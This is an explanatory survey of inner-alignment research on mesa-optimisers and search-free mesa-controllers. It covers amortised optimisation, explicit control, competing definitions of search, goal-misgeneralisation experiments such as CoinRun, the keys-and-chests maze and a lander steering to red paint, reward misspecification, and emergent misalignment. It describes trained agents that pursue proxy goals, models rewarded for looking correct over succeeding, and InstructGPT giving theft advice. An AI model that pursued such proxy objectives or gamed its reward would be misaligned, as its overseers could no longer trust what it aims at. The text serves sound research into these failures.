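w = the weights that minimise the average error between f(x; w) and y* over the examples.

Afterwards the response to x is simply f(x; w), and the system no longer has to minimise anything.

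Millidge originally wrote this in the notation of Bayesian statistics, where the task is to find the probability distribution that best fits an observation. Commenters pointed out that his formulas maximised measures of error instead of minimising them. One commenter also objected that the same symbol seemed to stand for both a network's outputs and its parameters, and proposed the simpler formulation on which the two expressions above are based.

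Training can also adjust the weights directly to lower L, without examples of good responses, as Amos (2022) describes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. The one-weight controller in the previous section learned this way. For a network that compresses images of handwritten digits, Amos reports that the amortised part handles a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in about 0.4 milliseconds, whereas solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds.

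Another commenter on Millidge's post described a direct comparison using language models. Developers can train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and use it in two ways. They can have the language model write many answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use the scores to train the language model until a single answer tends to score well. The second method takes more computation beforehand and much less per question.

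Millidge argues that direct and amortised optimisers would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best response, while an amortised one would only make the best possible predictions from its data. If the data consisted of weak players' chess games, a better predictor would imitate weak players more accurately. A commenter replied that in reinforcement learning, developers mostly use extra computing power to gather more experience, so the data would eventually include the better solutions too. Given this reply, Millidge's claim holds only for training on a fixed set of data.

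Many systems combine both methods. Amos calls a model semi-amortised if it still uses the objective after training, usually several times, and fully amortised if it doesn't. A semi-amortised model might start with a learned guess and improve it with a few steps of gradient descent. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned judgements about moves and positions to guide a search. Millidge thinks people also combine the two, responding mostly from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and difficult.

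"Amortised" describes how a policy came about, so an amortised policy may still search. Training could store a mapping that runs a search each time it is used. Millidge acknowledges this, but a commenter complained that he left it to a postscript even though it affects his claims about how amortised systems behave.

### Two kinds of stored solution

Chess endgame tables are very large lookup tables. The program that builds one starts with every position in which a player is checkmated and works backwards. It marks the positions from which a player can checkmate in one move, then those from which every reply by the opponent leads to a marked position, and so on. An ending with a king and rook against a king has at most 64 × 63 × 62 arrangements, or about 250,000, and twice as many positions because either player may be about to move. Existing tables cover all endings with up to seven pieces,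 including the kings. A single combination of seven different pieces can have more than 3 trillion arrangements.

These tables usually store the outcome of each position, so a program that uses one looks up the position each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best outcome. Strictly speaking, the program is comparing candidates, although it looks only one move ahead. If each entry stored the best move instead, the program would play exactly as before without comparing anything.

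A small change of objective can make such a table wrong. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. If this counted as a win for the opponent instead, the pieces would move as before, but many endings with a king and pawn against a king would change from draws to wins. The builders would have to work backwards again from a different set of final positions.

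A table of separate entries is awkward for quantities such as temperature, which can take any value in a range. Explicit model predictive control instead stores a formula for each region of situations. It solves the problem beforehand for all the situations it covers, whereas ordinary model predictive control searches again at every step. *Explicit Model Predictive Control with Quantum Encryption* (2026) restates the classical result that, under certain standard conditions, a finite number of regions is enough and the best response within each region is a linear formula plus a constant.

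The controller from the previous section becomes an example if its correction u cannot be larger than 1 in either direction. With the same penalties as before, the best policy has three regions, which depend on the distance x from the target:

- If x is below −1.618, u = 1.
- If x is between −1.618 and 1.618, u = −0.618x.
- If x is above 1.618, u = −1.

Starting from x = 10, the controller subtracts 1 nine times to reach 1, then moves x to 0.38 and then to 0.15. At each step it only has to check which region x is in and apply the formula for that region. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) describes this as turning calculation into table lookup, and applies it to keeping satellites pointed in the right direction. The method suits cheap hardware, and *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives*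 (2021) uses stored regions and formulas to control electric motors.

The simple example above needs only three regions, but the number can grow very quickly. If a controller plans ten corrections ahead, each can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives up to 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. *Fast Non-Parametric Learning to Accelerate Mixed-Integer Programming* (2019) warns that there may be exponentially many regions to compute and store, and *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) concludes that the explicit method is practical only for small problems with short planning horizons. Like the grid table, the explicit method can run out of storage long before the on-the-spot calculation becomes difficult.

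Explicit control can be retargeted. In *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024), the stored formulas take both the current state and the desired value as inputs, so an operator can change the target without recomputing the formulas. This corresponds to the 10,000-entry table that covers every goal. But as with the linear rule in the previous section, the balance between reducing errors and avoiding large corrections remains fixed.

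### The digger wasp

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often used a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as an example of effective but rigid behaviour. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow as food for her young and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular story, the experimenter can make her repeat this indefinitely.

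A very small decision tree would behave like the wasp in the story. It would drag the cricket to the entrance if the cricket was elsewhere, and go in to look if the cricket had just arrived there. Each response is sensible, and together they cope with many disturbances, such as the cricket rolling down a slope. The tree would loop because it doesn't record that it has already looked inside, and one extra bit of memory would fix this.

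Real wasps are less uniform than the story suggests. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the experiment in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and each time she went back in to inspect the burrow. But wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight inside after two or three interruptions. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the anecdote in 2013 and found that later experiments, the last of them published in 1985, also gave ambiguous results. Repeating the inspection may not even be a mistake, since something could have entered the burrow in the meantime. The story still shows how a fixed set of responses can fail, but it is poor evidence that insects work this way.

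### Two meanings of "search"

Explicit control also shows how loosely people use the word "search". The paper on electric motors says that its controller needs only a "search algorithm" when it runs, but this algorithm finds the region that contains the current state and does not compare possible corrections. The disagreement is more substantial in alignment research, where Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth have argued for different meanings of the word.

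For Vendrov, search means evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, which he equates with what Demski called selection in *Selection vs Control*. He considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His main example of something that does not search is a thermostat. He also wouldn't call a few steps of gradient descent from a good starting point very search-like, because most of the optimisation would have gone into producing that starting point.

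Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Evaluating consequences is how to check whether the process has succeeded, but the process need not work that way itself. In his example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour in their calendar, then picks a shop near where they will be at that time. Each constraint rules out a vast number of plans, and the person compares almost no complete ones. Wentworth considers retargetability the key property, partly because a planner that can accept any destination can also break a journey into parts and plan each part the same way.

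Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a procedure that solves systems of linear equations without trying possible solutions. Another participant thought it would include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This excludes the table for one goal, but the table for every goal is still a borderline case, because 100 goals are a lot for a table but very few for a general problem-solver.

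| System | Compares many candidates | Solves a broad class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search that accepts any map and goal | Yes | Yes, among route problems |
| Brute-force program for one padlock | Yes | No |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | No | Yes, among linear equations |
| Person planning a shopping trip | Hardly | Yes |
| Grid table for every goal | No | Borderline |
| Grid table for one goal | No | No |
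| Thermostat | No | No |

The padlock program, Gauss–Jordan elimination and the person each meet only one of the two definitions, but both definitions classify the systems at the two ends of the table the same way. The definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is closer to Vendrov's meaning, but Wentworth says that the paper's arguments concern general problem-solving. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't really know what search is, because the possible search algorithms seem far more varied than the usual examples.

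Vendrov's narrower meaning of "search" is useful for studying mesa-controllers because researchers could look inside a network for candidates and their scores. But if they found none, the network might still be able to solve a wide range of problems. A policy could do no search in Vendrov's sense and still make good plans for new goals it is given, as the person planning a shopping trip does.

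## How does training produce a controller that aims at the wrong objective?

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski took seriously his colleagues' doubt that a network would memorise effective strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. The doubt is reasonable for a literal lookup table, because training changes an entry when the change improves the score, so it doesn't favour moves that lead to some other goal.

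But Demski expected trained policies to compress their strategies, and a short rule that covers the training situations also gives a response in situations that never came up in training, where it may lead to an outcome other than the intended one. The skills the network already has can serve both the intended objective and the wrong one, so it doesn't have to learn a second set.

The wrong objective may be a proxy, a feature that correlated with success in training but may not later. It may also be an intermediate aim that was useful for the task. Or the training reward itself may have been wrong, in which case the policy aims at what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted.

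### The lander and the red crater

Matthew Barnett devised an example of a proxy that needs no search. His earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, had given few examples of malign generalisation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, was puzzled that Barnett would fall back on the broader idea without a concrete failure in mind.

Barnett then described a "switch-case agent", named after a programming construct that selects one of several listed actions. On each pass through a loop, the agent works out which of several states the world is in, then carries out the actions stored for that state. It never ranks actions by how well they serve an objective.

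His example is a simulated lunar lander. The training reward is for landing on a pad, which is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The resulting program has three rules:

- If the red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right thruster at 50 per cent.
- If the red ground is to the right, fire the left thruster at 50 per cent and the right thruster at 45 per cent.
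- If the red ground is directly below, fire both at 35 per cent.

Now suppose the real pads are blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers to the crater as competently as it once steered to the pads. It still corrects deviations from its target, as a thermostat does, but the target is wrong. Barnett conceded that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining instead a lunar vehicle that drives into the crater when it should have waited for instructions.

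The lander correctly detects where the red ground is, even when it heads for a crater instead of a pad. Better information about the terrain would therefore not fix the problem, and a sharper camera might make it hit the crater more accurately. Barnett used the word "mistaken" to describe this behavior, but warned that it makes the program sound too much like a person.

### Why training might favour the paint

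Barnett wrote his program by hand, so it doesn't show that training would produce one like it. A small calculation shows how training could produce one.

Suppose the pad is x metres to the right of the lander, with negative numbers for the left, and the ideal response is a sideways push of x. The policy receives one signal from the flags and another from the paint. The paint fills more of the camera image, so its signal is three times as strong, 3x compared with x. The policy has two adjustable weights:

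push = a × (flag signal) + b × (paint signal).

Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error between the push and x. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the signal that weight multiplies, so every update changes b by three times as much as a. The error reaches zero when a + 3b = 1. Since b = 3a, training ends with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, and the paint accounts for nine-tenths of every push.

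For the test, put the flags 10 metres to the left of the starting point and the red paint 10 metres to the right. When the lander is at position p,

push = 0.1 × (−10 − p) + 0.9 × (10 − p) = 8 − p.

The push always points toward p = 8, so the lander settles there from any starting point, 2 metres from the paint and 18 metres from the flags. The policy contains only two multiplications and an addition, and it steers toward red ground even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

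The weights a = 1 and b = 0 would have been perfect in training and would also have found the flags in the test. Training produced different weights because of its inductive biases, here the starting weights and the strength of the signals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. Its lemma is that training in such an environment may produce an agent that optimises the other objective elsewhere. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which depends on the inductive biases.

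### Does a list of rules have an objective?

Evan Hubinger replied to Barnett that the switch-case agent is an optimiser whose objective depends on a switch statement, so it fits the existing framework. He accepted that simple agents like the lander might keep their capabilities but lose the intended objective without optimising anything. He thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would probably need optimisation, but he was quite uncertain.

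Barnett gave the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. An observer could say that this person maximises the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it is more natural to state the two rules. Barnett thought the choice of description had practical consequences, because a method for inspecting networks might assume that a system searches for ways to achieve a well-defined objective, and would then fail on a system made of nested rules.

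Hubinger thought that piecewise objectives were quite natural and that a switch statement would be fairly easy to interpret. He was more concerned about objectives that change in a feedback loop with a system's own optimisation, as he thought human objectives do. Barnett responded that an observer could equally describe a calculator as maximising the probability of the outputs that its source code produces. He argued that at some point, describing a system's supposed objective adds nothing to a description of its code.

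Hubinger's description fits an agent in which each rule starts a search with its own criterion, but not the lander, whose rules only set the thrusters and never score anything. Barnett's comparison with a calculator also goes too far for the lander, because the description "steers to red ground" predicts where it will end up from untried starting points, even though no such objective appears in the program.

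Barnett wanted his example to cover much more capable agents. He imagined one with the same outer loop but a vast range of subroutines, including ones that prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent.

A commenter objected that computing the fastest route does involve search. The commenter doubted that an agent whose subroutines could not search, separately or together, could compete with agents that search at least as much as people do, since evolution could have given humans only bundles of heuristics but did not. The commenter then noticed that Barnett had allowed subroutines that search, and parodied the idea with an agent that cries if it is in pain, moves forward and grins if it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action that will produce the most grandchildren. The first two rules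 hardly matter to whether this agent is an optimiser.

Barnett answered that the search in his example was only a tool and that the outer loop was the misaligned part. The commenter accepted that this was a different claim from the one they had criticised. Barnett's point about where misalignment can arise is fair, but it weakens his example as an argument about search-free mesa-controllers, because the agent with powerful subroutines gets much of its competence from search. The lander does show that a policy without search can steer to the wrong place.

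### Coins and cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that trained agents can keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. The experiments used small networks in simple video games, but the researchers controlled what the agents encountered in training, so the source of each failure is unusually clear.

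The games came from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. Agents normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

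Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results, even though the incentive was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still ran into a randomly placed coin half the time, for example, it would lose an average of only 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level, or 1 per cent of the maximum score.

The training method also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. So maximising the critic's estimate was not the policy's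 mesa-objective, but the policy could still have been searching for ways to go right.

Their maze experiment used an idea of Hubinger's. The agent, drawn as a mouse, learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. This proxy was harder to remove than the one in CoinRun. Agents kept relying on location even when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region near the corner, and they stopped only when the region became quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner first takes little extra time when the cheese is always nearby.

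In a second maze, the agent could not rely on location. It learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and when later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted lines, since the training reward fit a goal of finding yellow things equally well. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the comparison in simpler mazes, where random movement usually reached one of the objects. Reaching an object was therefore poor evidence of skill, so the study measured capability and preference separately.

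### Keys that open nothing

A useful intermediate aim can also become a controller's target. Demski expected this to be especially common without search, because the controller's goal has to simplify the problem rather than just restate it. A chess program can store the rule for checkmate and search for moves that lead to it, but a controller that doesn't search needs a target that helps it choose the next move, such as controlling the centre of the board. He also thought effective strategies tend to share such aims, whether or not a planner produced them.

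Barnett had proposed a test of this before Langosco and colleagues ran it. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The number of chests it can open is

chests opened = the smaller of (keys collected, chests reached).

The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. This looks more like an attraction to the image of a key than a plan for opening chests, although a planner with a poor world model might do the same.

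The agent probably learned about keys more easily because they appeared more often than rewards. Valuing keys too highly also reduced its reward only slightly. Langosco and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 100 steps late reduced its value by only about 10 per cent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same task with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. It treats the two goals as only approximately indistinguishable in the first arrangement, because an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them slightly too early. So a proxy can survive training even if it is slightly worse than the intended objective.

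### What the experiments show about search

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the path as the work of an "agent" pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as the output of a "device" following a fixed rule. They average the probability of the path over many possible rewards, and then over many possible devices:

P_agent(path) = the sum over rewards R of P(path given R) × P(R),

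P_device(path) = the sum over devices d of P(path given d) × P(d).

A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition gives no threshold for low reward.

They tried the comparison on paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led directly to the old goal after the goal had moved, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route.

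An "agent" in this test need not search. A table that stores a direction for every square, like the one in the previous section, could produce exactly the direct paths and would count as an agent. The devices in the test could not be tables of this kind, because they could respond only to the type of square they were facing, such as a wall or an empty square.

Langosco and colleagues did not check whether their trained policies searched, and they write that their 2021 work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their networks had no memory and received one frame at a time, so any search would have had to fit within a single pass through the network. That makes a long search difficult but does not rule out a short one. Barnett had assumed that a small feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers only once, would do no explicit search on the keys-and-chests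 task. The experiment confirmed the behaviour he expected but did not test that assumption. Other researchers later examined the internals of a maze-solving network.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and stated that the failure can occur without search. Their definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. This excludes some search-free mesa-controllers, such as the grid robot, which a little tuning cannot redirect because it has a table for only one goal. Shah and colleagues would call the robot's reliable return to the old goal a failure of capability, but the robot would still be a mesa-controller in Demski's sense.

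### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training method and a network that had memory. Their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by running into them. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make agents find it anywhere in a level. The network's memory could let a search continue from one step to the next, so this experiment does even less than the original to rule out search.

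Their Monster Gridworld gives another example of an intermediate aim. An agent on a 14 by 14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn nothing. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The 25-step episodes did contain evidence that apples mattered and shields did not, but agents that overvalued shields still scored well in them.

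In Tree Gridworld, the agent's own success caused the shift. The agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and new trees appeared more often when more were standing. The probability of a new tree at each step was about 29 per cent with nine trees standing and 9 per cent with one, but only one in a million with none. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster always earned it more points. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

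In a later discussion of goal misgeneralisation, a commenter argued that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects itself, because it acts on the wrong goal, receives a poor reward and adjusts. The commenter made an exception for irreversible actions. The two versions of Tree Gridworld illustrate both the rule and the exception.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that misgeneralised although nobody designed it to. It learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have done by moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was also a failure but a much less serious one.

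Shah and colleagues did not test whether any of these trained agents searched. Their only clear case of search is a simple flight-booking assistant that they constructed to score every available flight and pick the highest. The customer, Alice, dislikes cost, stops and night flights, while the assistant infers her preferences from earlier choices:

Alice's score = −cost − 5 × stops − 3 (if at night),

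assistant's score = cost − 5 × stops + 2 (if at night).

Alice once chose a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her scores for these are −10, −12 and −13, and the assistant's are 9, 1 and 3, so both rules put the same flight first. But if the choice is between a non-stop day flight at 3 and a non-stop night flight at 9, her rule scores the day flight higher, by −3 to −12, and the assistant's rule scores the night flight higher, by 11 to 3. The assistant goes wrong because its training examples fit more than one objective. The lander that follows paint goes wrong for the same reason, although it doesn't compare options.

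Shah and colleagues caution that many of their examples were deliberate demonstrations and are little evidence of how common the problem is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a broader study of whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour from the way they trained it. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

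### When the reward is wrong

A controller can also aim at the wrong objective because training worked perfectly. Take the heated room with a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high, and suppose that the training reward is

reward = −(sensor reading − 20)².

The reward is highest when the room is at 15 degrees, so a well-trained controller will hold it there. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy scores badly on the training reward in the new situation. This controller continues to score well. Training in more varied weather would not help, because the reward would be just as wrong in every kind of weather.

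Demski's example is GPT-3, an early large language model trained to continue human text, not to give the most useful answer. He expected it to follow a prompt containing spelling mistakes with more spelling mistakes and, to some extent, to do the same with reasoning mistakes. He said he had no idea whether GPT-3 searched internally. Training on human ratings can introduce a different error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such feedback may reward looking correct instead of actually succeeding, and that over a long task a small difference in objective can affect many actions before anyone notices.

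It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or the reward encouraged the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, was supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggested that most of its training questions had been innocent, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward encouraged it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent.

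### Language models

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the ambiguity without any reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as j + o − 6 and the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to answer once it had all the values. Gopher's weights did not change, so the examples in the prompt took the place of training. The experiment did not examine whether Gopher compared possible replies internally.

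More recent research on language models has found a broader kind of unintended generalisation, called emergent misalignment. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, and it becomes misaligned in many other areas. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralisation as a case of unintended generalisation. However, the CoinRun agent consistently headed for one place, whereas a model could give bad answers on many subjects without steering toward any single outcome. Emergent misalignment would be evidence of a mesa-controller only if the bad behaviour in different areas served a common objective.

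## Does training favour search or search-free strategies?

The CoinRun agent could have learned to plan a route to the right or to react to whatever was on the screen, and either would have earned the reward. When two kinds of policy score equally well in training, which one the agent learns depends on inductive biases, and theorists disagree about whether these favour search. The argument for search is that a short procedure can replace a long list of responses. The main argument against it is that search uses a lot of computation every time it runs.

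### A short program in place of a long list

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the compression argument with a maze. A policy could store every turn of the route. If the route has 10,000 turns, each left, right or straight on, the list takes about 16,000 bits. A simple route-finding program might take 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, however long the maze is. A training process that strongly preferred short programs could therefore produce a mesa-searcher from a single maze, and the mesa-searcher could solve other mazes too. Compression only works if the task has some structure, so a classifier trained on random labels has no shorter rule to find.

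The argument also depends on training favouring simple policies. Hubinger and colleagues point to explicit complexity penalties, designs that reuse the same weights in several places, and the limited size of any network. They also cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth explains the preference by counting weight settings. Suppose a network has 100 weights. One policy needs 10 of them to lie within a particular tenth of their range, and another needs 20. The remaining weights can have any value. A random setting has a 1 in 10^10 chance of producing the first policy and a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing the second. The first policy takes up 10 billion times as much of the space of possible networks, so training is more likely to find it.

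### When the situations vary

Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to become more useful as the training situations become more varied. Their model measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning responses in advance, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that then contributes x bits of its own in every situation. If there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to be divided between them, so each situation receives

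(P − f(x))/N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x that makes this total largest. They do not specify f, but setting P to 10,000 and f(x) to x² shows the pattern.

| Situations | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from search, per situation | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 or more | 0 | 100 | 100% |

A search procedure is equally useful in every situation, while a tuned response helps in only one. Search therefore contributes almost nothing when there are 10 situations but everything when there are 200.

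Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For search-free mesa-controllers, the most questionable is that each situation needs a completely different policy. On the open grid, one rule comparing rows and columns handled all 10,000 combinations of start and goal, so a training process that found this rule would not have to divide its effort among them. The model compares search with separate memorised responses and leaves out compact rules, which Demski expected training to produce.

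The 2019 paper includes several other considerations, and they don't all favour search. Developers of many systems at the time used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which made it sensible to do most of the optimisation in training and leave the network with well-tuned heuristics. Gradient descent also has to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. For example, a network that generates candidate plans but cannot yet score them gains nothing from generating them. But training a network to predict people may favour search, because people often plan, and a network that can model their planning might be able to use the same machinery for its own.

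### Heuristics that serve many goals

A simple search is slow, and rules of thumb that speed it up can take a lot of space. If every goal needed its own rules, a fast search would no longer be short. Wentworth answers this with two further arguments.

First, useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not on the goal. For someone with very little free time, finding a gap in their calendar is a good first step whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. A planner can also generate heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints, a technique called problem relaxation. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so a planner can use straight-line distance to decide which parts of the real maze to explore first. The same short method works for any start and finish, so it covers a very large number of goals.

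Wentworth's second argument is that problems contain smaller problems of the same kind, as a long journey contains shorter ones. A network could store a separate procedure for each part, but a single reusable procedure that accepts any start and destination is more compact. This favours a retargetable search over one with a single goal built in.

Both arguments assume that the training situations are varied and that the network can represent such a procedure. They also concern search in Wentworth's broad sense. So even if he is right, training might produce general planners that, like the person planning a shopping trip, compare hardly any candidates and so are not mesa-searchers in the narrower sense.

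### The cost of running a search

Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects to the measure of simplicity behind the compression argument. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It doesn't count how long the program runs. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The program is very short but needs an average of about 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items.

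Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. But when developers train a neural network, they fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent looks for the weights that use it best. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A shorter program would not get any more steps, and a search would use computation and memory that could have gone into a better direct response.

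The cost of brute-force search grows quickly. If there are b options at each step and the plan has d steps, the search has to evaluate

b × b × … × b = b^d plans.

Vendrov's network performs 5 billion multiplications and additions in total. If evaluating a plan takes 1,000 of these, which is probably too few for a complicated environment, the network can evaluate 5 million plans. With 10 options at each step, it can cover all 1 million plans of six steps but not the 10 million plans of seven. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so 5 million evaluations would cover all 1.5 million sequences of four moves but not the 53 million sequences of five.

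Good heuristics can greatly reduce these numbers. If they leave only three moves worth considering each time, there are 4.8 million sequences of 14 moves, which fits within the budget. But the network also has a fixed number of layers, which process information in order. It can evaluate different sequences side by side, but within one sequence it has to predict the first move's result before the second's. If each prediction takes five layers, a network with 50 layers can look at most ten moves ahead, even if it has computation to spare.

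Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent selects strongly for short programs. A commenter on his post defended the compression argument by arguing that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single square matrix of weights. Some matrices behave more simply because they discard information, but a random matrix almost certainly doesn't discard any, and its behaviour generally has no description shorter than the matrix itself. In my example with 100 weights, by contrast, simple policies left most weights free.

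A real network may be closer to either of the two, depending on its design. *Searching for Search* acknowledges that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect.

Vendrov allows for several exceptions. Randomised mazes have few regularities for a direct response to exploit, so search is at little or no disadvantage there, and simplicity could then favour search. Evolution is another exception, because it has to encode the design of a brain in a limited amount of DNA, which favours compact designs. Future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for instance if many computers shared the training over slow connections.

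Vendrov also limits his conclusion to search. Gradient descent might well produce controllers, including thermostat-like ones that represent a desired outcome. If he is right, search-free mesa-controllers become more likely. A commenter objected that search seems central to human abilities, and that Vendrov should describe an equally capable algorithm that doesn't use it. Vendrov admitted that he had only vaguely suggested hierarchical control, in which higher-level controllers set targets for lower-level ones.

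Another commenter expected networks to learn a much more efficient search guided by many heuristics. Vendrov agreed that networks might already be doing something like this. He added that an infinitely efficient search would be the same as optimal control, because it would never consider an inferior action.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Millidge reached a similar conclusion from the design of neural networks. Direct optimisation usually needs many repeated steps and the ability to branch, but a typical language model passes information through a fixed number of layers without loops. He thought this made it quite hard for a powerful mesa-optimiser to develop in such a model, though he was uncertain and expected that design changes could change this.

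The limit applies to one pass through the network. A language model makes a separate pass for each token (a word or part of a word) and can read everything it has already written. If it has 50 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it runs 500,000 layers in sequence. The text also serves as memory, so the model can write down a plan, assess it, and return to an earlier alternative. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that memory would favour mesa-optimisation, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation.

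In principle, this removes the restriction on which algorithms a model can run. *Autoregressive Large Language Models* (2024) extends the usual text generation process to handle long inputs, and shows that a language model can then act as a Lag system, an early model of computation that treats its memory as a circular queue. It also proves that a restricted Lag system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. This shows what is possible, but gives no reason to think that ordinary training will lead a model to search.

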